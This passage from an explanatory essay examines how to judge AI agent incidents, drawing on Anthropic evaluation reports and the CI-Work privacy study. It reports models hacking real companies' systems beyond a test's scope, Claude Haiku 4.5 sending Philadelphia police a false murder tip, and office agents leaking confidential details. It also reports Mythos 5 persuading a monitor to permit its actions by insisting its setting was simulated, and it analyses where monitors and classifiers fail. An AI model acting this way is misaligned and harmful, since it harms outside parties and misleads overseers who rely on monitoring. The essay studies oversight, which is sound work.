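Anthropic also tested whether clear instructions would have stopped the model, by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A judge who saw only the last two turns would miss a reminder three turns back and would not know that the model was breaking an instruction.

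### Permission, luck and attempts to stop

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different excuse. In its written reasoning, it described its target as a real company with real users, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the name nearly matched the fictional target's. Anthropic again edited the record and replayed the decision.

| Added to the record | Replays in which the model acted against the company |
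|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, so the fall from 69% to 23% is very unlikely to be chance. With the notice in place, Opus 4.7 mostly just read pages or data. So it responded to information about permission, while more evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already accepted that. The agent's main fault was that it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, and a judge who asked only whether it knew its target was real would miss this.

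In the third incident, an internal research model broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. A judge reading the record would give it some credit, which is fair as a verdict on that run. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would still have had a 57% chance of continuing after 100 more actions, though Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. The verdict is therefore a poor guide to what the model would do in another run.

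Earlier events can also soften a verdict. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised the task was now impossible, and tried to end it. The stop command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into a third party's machine. Someone who saw only the break-in would not know that the testers had left the model no way to stop. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, largely because of the model's attempts to stop.

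A faulty test setup does not explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The setting matters just as much when the systems really are simulated. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The first verdict is easy because no outsider could come to harm. The third is harder than in the real incidents, because a model looking for an excuse and one that has correctly noticed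 flaws in the simulation can write the same reasoning. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these rates apply to the real world.

### The tip to the police

Malicious software looks alarming even out of context, but a message that begins "I may have information regarding this case" looks like an offer of help. The writer recalls seeing someone who matched the description near the scene and asks the reader to get in touch if this is relevant. A rater who saw only the text would have no reason to object.

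Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the message and submitted it on July 18, 2026 through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model had witnessed nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's account, reports that the page did not even describe the killer.

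The tip did little harm, because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But the model could not have counted on that, and a detective who believed the tip might have wasted time on it or suspected an innocent person.

It is less clear whether the model broke its instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A strict reader could call a false tip about a murder destructive, while a more literal one could say the model had performed an example task on a web page, as instructed.

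The third verdict is the easiest. The fact that the model had seen nobody was enough to show that the tip was false, and the page was about a real murder, which was a good reason not to invent a witness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted among its categories of unintended behaviour. A filter for insults or threats could not have caught the tip, since a real witness could have sent the same words.

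### Sensitive information in an office agent's message

An agent can also do harm by sending true information to someone who should not have it. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 invented office tasks in which an agent searches emails, chats and documents and then writes to a particular person. By default, the material contains four items that the message needs and four that are related to the task but inappropriate for that recipient. The final message alone may not show which of its details came from a confidential source.

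Fu and colleagues had three office workers with privacy training check their automatic judge, GPT-5.2. The workers saw an agent's final action beside the sensitive items and were asked whether the agent had used any of that information. They did not need to read the rest of the run. Pairs of workers agreed 84% to 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.658.

The automatic judge matched the majority verdict of the three workers 88% of the time. It rarely raised a false alarm, and in 38 of the 43 mismatches it missed a use of the information that most of the workers had noticed.

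The missed cases are about 10% of the total, as Fu and colleagues say, but most of the items in that total had not been used. The agreement rates and kappa imply that people saw use in about 34% of roughly 360 judgements, or around 120. The judge therefore missed nearly a third of the cases that people found. If it missed the same share throughout the main experiment, the true leakage rates would be more than a third higher than the published ones, which Fu and colleagues rightly treat as a lower bound.

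They also conclude that whether an agent used an item is largely a matter of observation rather than opinion, but their data do not support this well. Workers from the same pool agreed about equally often (81% to 88.5%, kappa 0.685) in a separate task, where they judged whether sharing each item would be appropriate, which is much more a matter of opinion. An agent can paraphrase an item or let it shape the message without repeating it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as use.

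The study also shows why breaking instructions and causing harm need separate verdicts. In one test case, a manager asks an agent to send an employee feedback on his code. In another version, the manager also tells the agent to mention that the manager is considering delaying the employee's promotion. An agent that does so obeys its instructions but still passes on information the employee was not supposed to receive. When users pointed agents to sensitive material in this way, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled from a baseline of 28%. Part of that increase comes from agents doing as they were told, which is a different fault from leaking something nobody asked them to include.

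### Whether the judge should see the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning may help a judge work out what the agent knew, but it is also the agent's own account of its conduct and can make a bad action look justified. Anthropic tested this with a *monitor*, a model that reads runs and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, judged two of the incidents with and without the reasoning.

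| Run | With the agent's reasoning | With only the messages, actions and tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident | Would probably have missed it |

Showing the monitor an agent's reasoning led it to miss one incident and catch another. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this false claim as a reason to permit its actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor no longer saw the claim. The internal research model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company, and the monitor relied on that admission because the harm was not obvious from the rest of the record.

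A developer could have the monitor judge every run twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and send a run to a person if either verdict is unfavourable. On these results, that would have caught both incidents. It would also raise more false alarms, though Anthropic does not say how many. A monitor that sees only actions might flag half of what an agent does in any hacking exercise, even when the agent stays within its limits. The rise from 1% to 50% is good evidence that the reasoning misled the monitor, but it does not show that judging actions alone is generally more accurate. Anthropic also did not compare the monitor's verdicts, with or without the reasoning, to people's labels for each action.

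Another Anthropic safeguard, its *cyber classifiers*, blocks requests and actions that could be part of an attack, whoever asked for them. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main incidents, including many from before the models had reached the internet, when the models were still working on the exercise they had been given. The classifiers would have prevented all three incidents, but they would also have blocked the legitimate test, so Anthropic turns them off for such evaluations.

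A third system judges each action just before the agent carries it out, and is meant to allow what the user wants. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that this model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the system was instructed to allow. Information about what the user permitted helps a judge approve legitimate actions, but it can also lead the judge to approve illegitimate ones that resemble them.

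### Runs too long to read

The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and some contained around 2,000 actions. Few people could read even one closely, and developers have to check millions. After the July report, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records.

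The new search first picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. At ten minutes per record, one person would need more than 700 working years to do that review, so some automatic filter is unavoidable. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but Claude may share the weakness of the monitor that believed Mythos 5. If so, it could have missed a run with persuasive reasoning.

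The office workers in *CI-Work* did not have to search through everything the agent read, because the researchers had planted the sensitive items and could place them next to the final message. That works well in a test, but in a real run someone first has to find the fact that matters, and that search is much of the work of judging.

Another shortcut is to stop the run and question the agent, but its answers depend heavily on how the judge asks. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had permission to enter the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had none. These more specific questions may have prompted it to think properly about the matter for the first time, or simply suggested the expected answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions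 and in 27% when promised that its operators would not read the reply. A judge can use such answers to decide where to look in the record, but they are weak evidence of what the model believed when it acted.

Summaries save the most time, but they can lose the doubts that a fair verdict depends on. Mythos 5's run was so long that the system twice replaced earlier material with a shorter version, a step called compaction, so that the model could continue. Anthropic paused the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share had fallen to between 5% and 25% before the first compaction, dropped to almost zero after it, and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second compaction, it rose to about 40%.

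This is only one run, and Anthropic does not report what each compaction left out. But the abrupt changes suggest that a shortened record can alter how a reader understands the same events, in either direction. A human judge given a summary based on the model's reasoning would face a similar risk. The summary might state as fact that the model was working in a simulated environment, and leave out that the model noticed a registration page "smells like the REAL internet".
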